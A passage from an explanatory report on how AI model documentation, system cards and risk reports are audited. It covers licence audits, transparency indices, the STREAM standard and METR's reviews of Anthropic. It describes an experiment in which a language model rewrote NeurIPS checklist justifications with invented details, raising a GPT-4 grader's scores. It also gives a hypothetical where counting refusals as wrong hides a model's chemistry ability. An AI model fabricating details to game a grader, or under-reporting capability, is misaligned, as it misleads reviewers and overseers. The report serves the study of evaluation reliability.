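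### Does a fuller card describe a better model?

Kadasi and colleagues also tested the models on three public sentiment-analysis datasets and compared each model's F1 score with how complete its card was. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive identifications that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds.

The correlation was weak, ranging from 0.02 to 0.23 depending on the dataset and the difficulty of the examples, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between complete information and a high download rank was much stronger, at 0.62. Good documentation may attract users, or developers may document popular models more thoroughly. Either way, a complete card is a better sign that a model is popular than that it is accurate.

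This is not a fault in the cards, since a card can describe a mediocre model thoroughly and honestly.

A card can also be complete but wrong. Kadasi and colleagues ran new tests on models with reported scores, and 88% did worse than reported. They conclude that about 88% of developers overstated their models' performance. This is too strong, because most cards did not identify the test data behind the reported score, so the researchers used other data from a similar field. A model trained on film reviews may score 0.90 on film reviews, as its card reports, and 0.60 on financial news.

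The models' average F1 score on 1,000 Reddit comments was 0.41, compared with 0.74 reported on their cards. The comments were mostly political and often sarcastic, and the four people who labelled them agreed only moderately. The drop is a good reason to test a model on one's own data, but weak evidence that the numbers on the cards were false. Showing that they were false would require repeating the original tests, which is impossible if the card does not name the data.

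### Licences as a test of correctness

Licences are easier to check because the label can often be compared with other evidence, such as the original dataset's terms. The AIBOM study found licence information in 73% of its records, but that figure measures only whether the information is present. Several audits have examined whether such labels are correct and whether anything supports them.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 widely used collections to their sources, with guidance from legal and AI experts. The journal version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), reported that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets and had error rates above 50%. A tool that only counts filled-in fields could detect the missing licences but would accept the wrong ones.

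Even a correct label may lack the documents behind it. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined datasets, models and applications labelled with one of three common permissive licences. These licences let people reuse and sell the work, provided they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. The researchers used software to look for both in the files:

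| | Datasets | Models | Applications on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with a permissive label | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
| Include the full licence text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Include a copyright notice | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
| Include both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

HH-RLHF, one of the four red-teaming datasets that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compared, has a licence label but no licence text. Large organisations did no better than average, and only 7 of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations had both.

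The design of the websites probably causes "permissive-washing", although the name suggests deception. Hugging Face asks for a licence as a line of metadata in the model card, while GitHub users usually add a separate licence file. Developers mostly do what each site's forms and customs encourage.

It is less clear how much the missing licence text matters. Anyone can easily find the standard wording of the MIT licence, and a developer who chose that label presumably meant it. Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse without the text is legally uncertain because the text contains the permission and its conditions, though they add that they are not lawyers. A missing copyright notice causes a more practical problem, because users have no notice to pass on.

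Even when a notice exists, models and applications often don't keep it. Only 16 of 58 models kept the notice from a fully documented dataset, and 121 of 2,104 applications (5.75%) kept the notice from a fully documented model.

This audit was also automated. It found the gap because it opened the files rather than only reading the label. Its test required a match with at least 90% of the licence's wording, which is much harder to pass by accident than a test for whether a field is filled in. The software missed some files stored in unusual places, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

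### Licences lost between Hugging Face and GitHub

An earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), looked for conflicts between a model's licence and that of its data, or between an application's licence and that of its model. In a typical conflict, the model's licence forbade certain uses, but the licence of the application containing it allowed any use.

They found conflicts in 17.5% of the links from datasets to models and 35.5% of the links from models to applications. These figures depend heavily on which licences count as compatible. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other sets of rules, one from the European Union's licensing tool and one from earlier research on software that uses AI models:

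| Compatibility rules | Dataset to model | Model to application |
|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues' own | 17.5% | 35.5% |
| European Union | 12.1% | 3.2% |
| Earlier research | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Under their own rules, most of the trouble arises when someone puts a model into an application, whereas under the European Union's rules it arises earlier, when someone trains the model. Both rows use the same data and licences.

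Most of the difference comes from licences written for AI models, which often restrict harmful uses. The European rules were made for ordinary software and do not cover those restrictions well, so 3.2% is probably too low. But 35.5% may be too high. Many applications include only a line of code that loads the model from Hugging Face, not the model itself, and their licences may be meant to cover only the code. A developer can reasonably share such code under a permissive licence if users still see and accept the model's terms. A lawyer would have to check how each application distributes the model.

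The analysis also relies on Hugging Face's licence labels. If a label is wrong, the program may report a conflict that does not exist or miss a real one, and the error rates found by the Data Provenance Initiative suggest that this could happen often. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that their software cannot correct errors in the source metadata.

### When a record needs several things at once

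Some uses of documentation require a combination of facts. An archivist who wants to preserve a model needs to know what it is, which model it came from and where the files are, and knowing only two of these may be useless. A completeness score can hide the missing fact, because it lets extra information in one category make up for missing information in another.

Lu, Qian and Jin (2026), in *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, tested for combinations of evidence. They collected 2,214 research papers about small or modified language models and the public metadata of 191,375 Hugging Face repositories. They rated each paper's evidence of the model's origin from 0 to 3 and its evidence of released materials from 0 to 4, and recorded whether a direct link connected the paper to the model or its code.

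| Evidence required | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any useful signal about origin, release or links | 2,008 | 90.7% |
| A usable origin, plus at least code or a training recipe | 401 | 18.1% |
| A usable origin, a direct link, and released materials such as the model's weights or data | 136 | 6.1% |
| The same, with several kinds of materials or a complete recipe | 50 | 2.3% |

Nine in ten papers would pass a test for any sign of documentation, but only about one in sixteen would pass a stricter test for enough coordinated evidence to identify and preserve the model. The main obstacle was that, of the 401 papers with a usable origin and some release, 265 offered only code or instructions, without the weights or other materials that the stricter test requires. Missing links explain little of the drop, since 400 of the 401 had a direct link.

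The figures also show that a well-documented origin gives a reviewer no particular reason to expect that the files are available. About 51% of the papers had a usable origin, and about 36% had at least code or a recipe. If the two were unrelated, about 18% of papers would have both, which is almost exactly what Lu and colleagues found.

The method combines the two kinds of machine scoring. A language model picks out possible evidence from the papers, with the supporting passage, and fixed rules then assign the rating. A person can trace a rating back to the text behind it, which is harder when three language models vote. One expert checked samples of the results, but no second expert did, so the study can't measure how much the judgements depend on that person.

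The check showed that "usable origin" is a loose standard. Of 200 records, 79% had enough evidence to place the model in a family, such as Llama, but only 28% clearly supported a single main origin. A family name is enough to catalogue a model in a digital library but not to trace a safety problem, because a family can include dozens of versions with different training data and safeguards, and a fault in one may be absent from the rest.

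## What do expert audits of system cards and evaluation reports find?

Unlike a program that counts fields, an expert can judge whether a safety test was any good. But the findings depend heavily on what the expert is allowed to see. Some auditors read only what a company publishes, some see a private draft, and in 2026 one group spent eleven weeks examining a company's internal data.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

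The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main model. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) presented its third and latest edition in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. It has 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. They fall into three groups:

| Group | Indicators | One of the questions |
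|---|---|---|
| Upstream: what went into the model | 34 | How much computing power did the final training run use? |
| Model: its properties, risks and release | 30 | How far do the training data overlap with the test questions? |
| Downstream: its use and effects | 36 | What are the five largest government contracts for the model? |

A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, so disclosing how much water training used counts as much as disclosing the results of the risk tests.

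The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. AI agents helped them search, but a person reviewed everything the agents found. They also gave companies a chance to clarify their practices and disclose more. The process took a year.

Developers' participation affects the scores. In 2024 the index required every company to submit a report, and companies used these reports to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The new disclosures are a good result for an audit, but relying on company reports means that a low score can reflect a company's unwillingness to fill in the researchers' forms. In 2025 the companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than the rest.

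The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36.

The fall in the average overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure. The index's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), says that the researchers made several indicators stricter, and four of the 13 companies were new. Without two of the new companies, xAI and Midjourney, the average would have been about 45.5. Still, there was some decline in disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

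Wan and colleagues found that most companies publish some evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often disclose too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model solved the test questions or had already seen the answers.

The researchers judge whether each disclosure is sufficient, so filling in a field is not enough to score on the index. They did not check IBM's answers against its internal records, so its score of 95 is good evidence that IBM answers questions about its model, but not that the answers are true.

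### Why xAI scores 14 in one ranking and about 80% in another

The AI Transparency Atlas, which grades public documents with three language models, scored xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta at around 80%, but xAI tied for last place in the index. The two differ in which models they cover, where they get their information and what they give points for, so the conflicting results don't necessarily mean that either is badly wrong.

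The gap for xAI may be partly due to the two studies assessing different models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Grok 3 as the xAI model in the index, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for Grok 4.1, a later version that xAI may have documented more thoroughly. This cannot fully explain why the rankings differ, because both studies looked at Meta's Llama 4. Meta scored around 80% in the Atlas, but in the index it was in a group of three companies that averaged 30.

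Differences in sources explain less than one might expect, because neither xAI nor Anthropic submitted a report to the index, so its researchers had to search for the information themselves, much as the Atlas does. The search service may have found documents the researchers missed, or the language models may have given credit for passages the researchers would have rejected.

The criteria differ much more. This table shows the share of points for each topic:

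| Topic | AI Transparency Atlas | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Risks, safety tests and safeguards on the model | 49% | 10% |
| Training data | 15% | 20% |
| Computing hardware, energy and related costs | 3% | 9% |
| Everything else, including use after release | 33% | 61% |

A company that documented its safety tests perfectly and disclosed nothing else would score 49% in the Atlas and 10 in the index. According to Mamirov and colleagues, the documents for Grok 4.1 focus on refusals, resistance to attacks, dangerous uses, data and training. The Atlas gives many of its points to those safety topics, while the index has dozens of indicators on matters that AI companies rarely discuss, such as who uses the model and how much.

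The criteria probably explain why all the developers scored lower in the index, but they do not fully explain why xAI was level with Anthropic in one ranking and far below it in the other. Scoring Grok 3 with the Atlas, or Grok 4.1 with the index, would show how much of that difference is due to the newer documents. Until then, a buyer who quotes either figure as xAI's transparency score would need to name the model and the topics.

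### STREAM and a single chemistry test

The index covers a whole company and can give only a few points to its safety tests. STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is applied to one test at a time. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The first version has 28 criteria in six categories and covers tests of whether a model has dangerous knowledge of chemistry or biology. Developers can use it as a checklist when writing a report, and outsiders can use it to judge the result.

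Suppose a system card says: "The model answered 61% of 500 hazardous chemistry questions correctly. This is below our 70% threshold, so we conclude that it gives novices no significant help." A tool that counts completed fields would record that the card has a chemical risk evaluation. A language model would probably label the passage "detailed" because it gives a sample size, a result and a threshold.

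STREAM also asks about the test items, the effort to draw out the model's full ability (known as elicitation), the human baseline and the reasoning from the result to the conclusion. Any of these could overturn the passage:

| What STREAM asks about | What the answer might be | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 400 of the questions came from school textbooks | The test says little about making a weapon |
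| Elicitation | The model refused 150 questions, and the testers counted these as wrong | The model got 305 of the 350 questions it answered right, or 87% |
| Human baseline | Doctoral students in chemistry scored 52% with internet access | A "low" score of 61% is better than trained people achieve |
| Reasoning | The company chose the 70% threshold after seeing the result | The threshold is no evidence of safety |

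The second row matters most if the company plans to release the weights, because other people can often train refusals out of an open model. The company would then have published a reassuring 61% for a model that could score at least that much, and perhaps close to 87%, without refusals.

A program could check whether a system card mentions each of these things, but it takes a chemist to judge whether 400 textbook questions are relevant to nerve agents. Without the test logs, the chemist still has to trust the developer's claim that the model refused 150 questions and not 50.

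*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. The reports predate the standard, so the comparison shows what developers chose to report without it, and gaps don't mean that they broke a commitment to follow it. According to the comparison's introduction, some developers share more details with government safety institutes than with the public. A thorough evaluation might therefore get a low STREAM score because its public report leaves out details.

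### How METR checked Anthropic's risk reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

METR (2026) published one such review in May, covering a section of Anthropic's February report that assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. To find this error, someone had to compare the summary with the underlying answers.

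METR also objected to the size of the survey, the wording of its questions and the lack of attention to AI that speeds up research without fully automating it. It concluded that the evidence was inadequate. Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation supported that conclusion. A good reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting the document that argues for it, and a single score would have to combine those two judgments.

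Such a review can also improve the document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

### A true sentence that left out the important part

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) would do well in a check for completeness. Its contents page lists numbered claims with supporting arguments, a section on limitations, an appendix on monitoring and Claude's review of one of the risk assessments. The report also includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research.

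In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described this as a belief that the work was not yet moving twice as fast.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR had, was less definite. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

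The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so a fact-checker with the private report might have approved it. It still gave readers the impression that the company was not close to two. This mattered because Anthropic treats faster AI research as an early warning of danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

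### What METR saw that readers could not

METR published that review alongside a wider study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's own list of what it saw, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes:

- measurements from two stages of training, and the computing power that went into each area
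- benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released
- Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work
- forecasts for a future model
- interviews with the staff involved.

METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, which lets an auditor place an unreleased model on the same timeline as public ones. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could explain the recent gains as a single jump, but that the unreleased models make that explanation much harder to believe. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

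METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
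|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Rates that would not have surprised METR | Around 1.3 or 3 times |

METR's overall judgement also rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so the table shows only part of METR's evidence. The table alone does not prove that the August wording was misleading, because METR's estimate describes October, while the August report covered models from July, and the speed of research is not quite the same as the speed at which models improve. The 1.97 is better evidence because it comes from figures in the private version of the August report.

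Inside access also produced evidence that would have been easy to misuse. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the staff were right, the company's models would not necessarily improve 12 times faster, because researchers may wait days for computing time to run an experiment that took minutes to write. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would still take about half as long as before.

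### Anthropic's response

Anthropic largely accepted the findings. According to an Associated Press report cited by Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on observations of current models.

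METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Anthropic said the information could help other developers progress faster.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

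The explanation is reasonable, since details of how to speed up AI research could worsen a race between companies. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and White called the information commercially sensitive. Outsiders cannot tell which redactions serve which purpose. A second auditor with the same access could check whether each redaction was necessary without publishing the redacted text.

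### Who controls what an auditor publishes?

METR's access to Anthropic has varied a great deal, even within a few months. For a system card in September, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The terms of these two reviews and the November assessment were:

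| Review | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all from Anthropic, plus METR's own tests over ten business days | It could review and edit METR's summary |
| October | Anthropic's internal risk report | It could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| November | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | It could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

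Counting redactions would be a poor way to measure an auditor's independence, because a company has nothing to remove from the report of an auditor who saw nothing secret. The review with the least evidence had the strongest veto and no redactions, while the one with the most evidence lost most of its best material to redaction.

METR's right to disclose redactions is useful because METR could tell readers whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material, whereas a black bar shows only that something is missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

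In October 2026, Anthropic set out newer terms for outside evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a particular scope of work. The four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

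Delaying an audit report can do as much damage as redacting it. If an auditor finds a serious problem a week before a model's release but publishes three months after the release, customers will already have built products on the model. METR's November review appeared 16 weeks after the July date of the models it covered. An agreement that allows delays should set a maximum length and preferably let the auditor announce immediately that a report is coming.

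### What the law requires

Wan and colleagues expect new laws to change what companies disclose. Two of the most important are the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Both mostly require companies to produce documents, but each has some rules about whether the contents are true.

| Rules | What developers must publish or provide | Rules that concern truth |
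|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | A public summary of the training data; technical documentation for the authorities on request; information for companies that build on the model | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to official requests; the European Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| EU Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign | For the most capable models, a safety report to the EU's AI Office and, where necessary, a public summary | Outside evaluators test the model, with some exceptions |
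| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework; a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments from large developers | A ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission the power to fine their developers from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

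A program could check most of the middle column, such as whether a company had posted its safety framework or whether a new model came with a report. Checking the last column requires investigators with access to evidence.

It can also be hard to tell when a company has broken a rule against false statements, and such a rule does little about true statements that are badly chosen. SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that writes "not yet by a factor of 2" when its central estimate is just under two would have a strong defence, even if "roughly two" would have been more informative.

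Compliance does not necessarily make a company much more transparent to the public either. Under the AI Act, companies report a model's training compute and energy use in technical documentation that goes to the authorities, so a company could provide all of these details and still earn no points for those topics in the index. In 2025, companies that had signed the Code of Practice scored only slightly higher than those that had not, and the difference came mostly from disclosing more about matters such as usage policies.

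SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This resembles METR's arrangement with Anthropic, except that under SB 53 the company describes its own redactions.

### Cost, coverage and repeatability

METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours. At that rate, auditing the 200 most downloaded models on Hugging Face would take one person 110 years. Most of those models do not need such an audit, and one investigation can cover several models from the same company. But the method cannot be applied to millions of models, whereas the AI Transparency Atlas grades a model for less than six cents.

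Coverage is therefore narrow. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The index scored eight others, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies that volunteer for an inside audit may be the ones with less to hide, so good results for them are weak evidence about the rest.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR still needs Anthropic's cooperation to do the same work next year, which is a reason to be tactful. It criticised Anthropic's reports in public anyway, but a smaller evaluator with only one client might find that harder.

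Anyone can rerun a FAIR test or count the fields in a model card, but other experts cannot repeat most of METR's work without the internal data. Even with the data, they might disagree about what it means. METR's own team was not unanimous that progress had doubled, and its estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration was a subjective judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the November assessment and Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed. In its formal review of the July models, METR called this only "plausible".

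Even the public numbers can be interpreted in different ways. METR offered two explanations for why the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the lower figure understates its progress. Two careful auditors could favor different explanations and report quite different rates. The best way to find out how often auditors would disagree like this would be to give a second team the same access and have it write down its conclusions before seeing METR's.

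## How can a documentation score rise while the documentation stays poor?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure can stop working once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point in the 1970s about British monetary policy. Suppose a health inspector notices that kitchens with hand-washing signs tend to be cleaner, and starts grading restaurants by their signs. Soon every kitchen, clean or dirty, has signs, and the grade no longer indicates hygiene.

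A filled licence field is a reasonable sign of a careful publisher when the field isn't scored. If a funder then requires a FAIR score of 80%, careless publishers will fill it in too, even if they aren't dishonest, because typing the name of a licence is much quicker than finding out who owns the data.

A score becomes less reliable the more easily people can raise it without improving the documentation, and the more they gain by doing so. Few grants or sales seem to depend on documentation scores so far, so most of the evidence shows only that people could exploit a weakness.

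### Declaring without proof

Many checks accept a declaration without verifying it. A variable ticked in NSDRA's form passes even if the data file lacks it, and licence labels work in much the same way. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced these labels along 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset to a Hugging Face model to a GitHub application.

One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that 1,656 applications use. It is labelled Apache-2.0, a permissive licence. Its metadata list 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared licence and three require anyone who adapts the data to keep the same terms. A tool that checks for a licence would pass the model, and so would a stricter one that compares the label with a list of standard licences.

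In 62.3% of the chains, at least one dataset, model or application had no declared licence. When the dataset had none, the model declared one in 88.8% of cases. Licences that require adaptations to keep the same terms carried over from dataset to application only 4.7% of the time, compared with 95.1% for permissive licences. The 95.1% figure is partly due to the popularity of permissive licences, since an application would also count if its developer picked one without checking.

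Jewitt and colleagues call this "license laundering", but a changed label is not always wrong. How far a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it is legally unsettled. Books3 is a clearer case, because this collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library circulated under an MIT licence that the rights holders had never granted. Anthropic, one of the companies that trained on Books3, later settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

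Unsupported declarations are common, although there is no evidence that developers make them to raise a score. The study was limited to models that list their training data, about 7.1% of those on Hugging Face. If an auditor penalised licence conflicts but not missing training data lists, developers would have a reason to delete theirs.

### Filling a field without informing anyone

Nearly every record from the AIBOM Generator got credit for a description that was only a placeholder. Some scoring formulas go further and give full credit for two words. The Weighted Card Completeness Index (WCCI), which Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026), in *AdaQE-CG*, proposed for measuring model and data cards, is an average over the card's fields:

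WCCI = sum of the field scores ÷ number of fields

A missing field scores 0. A filled field scores 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on whether confidence in the information is low, medium, high or certain. A field marked as not applicable scores 1.

In this invented example, three developers describe the same chat model using the eight fields in the study's model card. Developer A has run some safety tests and reports them with gaps. Developer B writes "not applicable" in four fields, and the program that reads the card accepts this. Developer C leaves those four fields blank.

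| Field | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intended use | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Generative capabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Performance metrics | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Safety considerations | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Training data | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Ethical considerations | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Caveats and recommendations | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5.25 | 7.25 | 3.25 |
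| WCCI | 66% | 91% | 41% |

B and C tell their readers equally little, but B scores 50 points higher. B also outscores A, the only one of the three who says anything about safety.

Some credit for "not applicable" is reasonable, since without it a card loses points for irrelevant topics, as happens in the AI Transparency Atlas. Even if inapplicable fields were left out of the average, B would still get 81% (3.25 ÷ 4) and beat A. Someone has to judge whether a "not applicable" label is justified. It never is for training data, because every chat model has training data.

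Developers do not appear to have used this loophole. Zhang and colleagues calculated the WCCI for 123,013 model cards collected in August 2025 and found that safety, ethics and performance metrics contributed almost nothing to the scores. Those fields would have scored well if many developers had marked them as not applicable. Most developers probably left them empty, as expected when nobody ranks them by the index.

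### Letting a language model write the card

AdaQE-CG is also the name of the same researchers' system for writing cards automatically. To fill each field, it first searches the model's research paper and Hugging Face page, refining its queries until it finds nothing new. If a field is still empty, it looks for cards of similar models and bases an entry on them.

The second step can fill a field with information that nobody has stated about the model. The rules forbid copying details unique to one model, such as its developers, but allow the system to infer intended uses and limitations. In the study's sample card for a coding model, the licence, "MIT", is marked as coming from this second step. An inferred licence does not give anyone permission to use the model, even though most similar models may well use the MIT licence. Readers of the card can see the mark, but it would be lost if someone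 copied only the word "MIT" into the model's metadata.

Zhang and colleagues had two language models and two groups of data science students rate the cards for faithfulness, meaning how well the text matches its sources, on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared the system's cards with ones that human annotators had prepared:

| Cards | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Students, group 1 | Students, group 2 |
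|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards, AdaQE-CG | 4.08 | 4.37 | 3.47 | 3.31 |
| Model cards, human | 4.09 | 4.26 | 3.69 | 3.53 |
| Data cards, AdaQE-CG | 4.26 | 4.37 | 3.39 | 3.15 |
| Data cards, human | 4.12 | 4.19 | 3.79 | 4.01 |

Both groups of students found the human-written cards more faithful. The language models preferred the machine-written data cards and disagreed about the model cards. One of these models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had written the machine's cards, so it may have been biased towards its own style, but that would not explain why GPT-5-nano preferred the same data cards.

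For the MetaGAI benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had ten language models write cards from research papers alone. These are four of the results for model cards, with completeness measured against a reference card and faithfulness rated by three other language models:

| Writer | Faithfulness (1 to 5) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.50 | 79% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.32 | 22% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.97 | 73% |
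| GPT-5-Nano | 3.38 | 13% |

Gemma-3-27B scores much higher than GPT-5-Mini on completeness, but its text is less faithful, so choosing between them by completeness would favor the less faithful model. The model with the most faithful text also had the most complete text, despite the study's reported trade-off. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between completeness and faithfulness is about 0.24, which, with so few models, is hard to distinguish from no relationship.

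These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well write better cards, but no model can report a safety test that is missing from the sources. MetaGAI's three drafting models wrote very similar texts about ethical considerations, mostly because the sources had little on the subject and all three used placeholder text instead. A reviewer could easily mistake this similarity for three independent confirmations.

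Software already writes some documentation. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of two million Hugging Face models that found documentation getting worse as developers relied more on templates and automatic generation. Hahnel's *FAIRdata.ai* describes a service that scores a research dataset under five frameworks, has a language model write the missing metadata, and scores the record again, without requiring the dataset's owner to do anything.

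Many datasets have single letters for variable names and descriptions such as "data for paper", a problem Hahnel's service addresses. But if a toxicology file has a column called "d", the language model has to infer whether it means dose or diameter, and the score could rise by the same amount even if the inference is wrong. The service labels each addition with the model that wrote it and a confidence level. These labels would help a careful reader find the guess, but someone who sees only the new percentage would miss it.

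### Persuading the grader

The NeurIPS conference requires a checklist of 15 questions with every paper, such as whether the paper reports error bars and discusses its limitations. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify each answer. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial at the 2024 conference in which GPT-4 was given the paper along with each answer and asked for comments and a score. Only the submitting authors saw the results.

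Authors volunteered 234 submissions. For each one, the assistant recommended improving the answers to at least 8 and at most 13 of the 15 questions. About 70% of the 63 authors who completed both surveys found the assistant useful, and a similar share planned to make changes. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness.

Authors often planned to change their checklist answers rather than the research paper. Fourteen said they would improve their justifications, and six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing. Among the 40 papers submitted twice, more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Longer answers can help readers find the relevant part of the paper, so the added length is not in itself a sign of gaming.

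To test gaming directly, Goldberg and colleagues then had another language model rewrite the justifications but left the papers unchanged. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications included invented details, such as hardware that the paper never mentioned. The assistant gave these justifications full marks even though it had the paper's text to check them against. The researchers concluded that such improvements "would add no real value for readers".

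The test showed that manipulation was possible but didn't show that authors were doing it, and they had little reason to when no reviewer would see the score. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so repeating the test on a current grader would show whether the problem remains.

### How reliable are newer graders?

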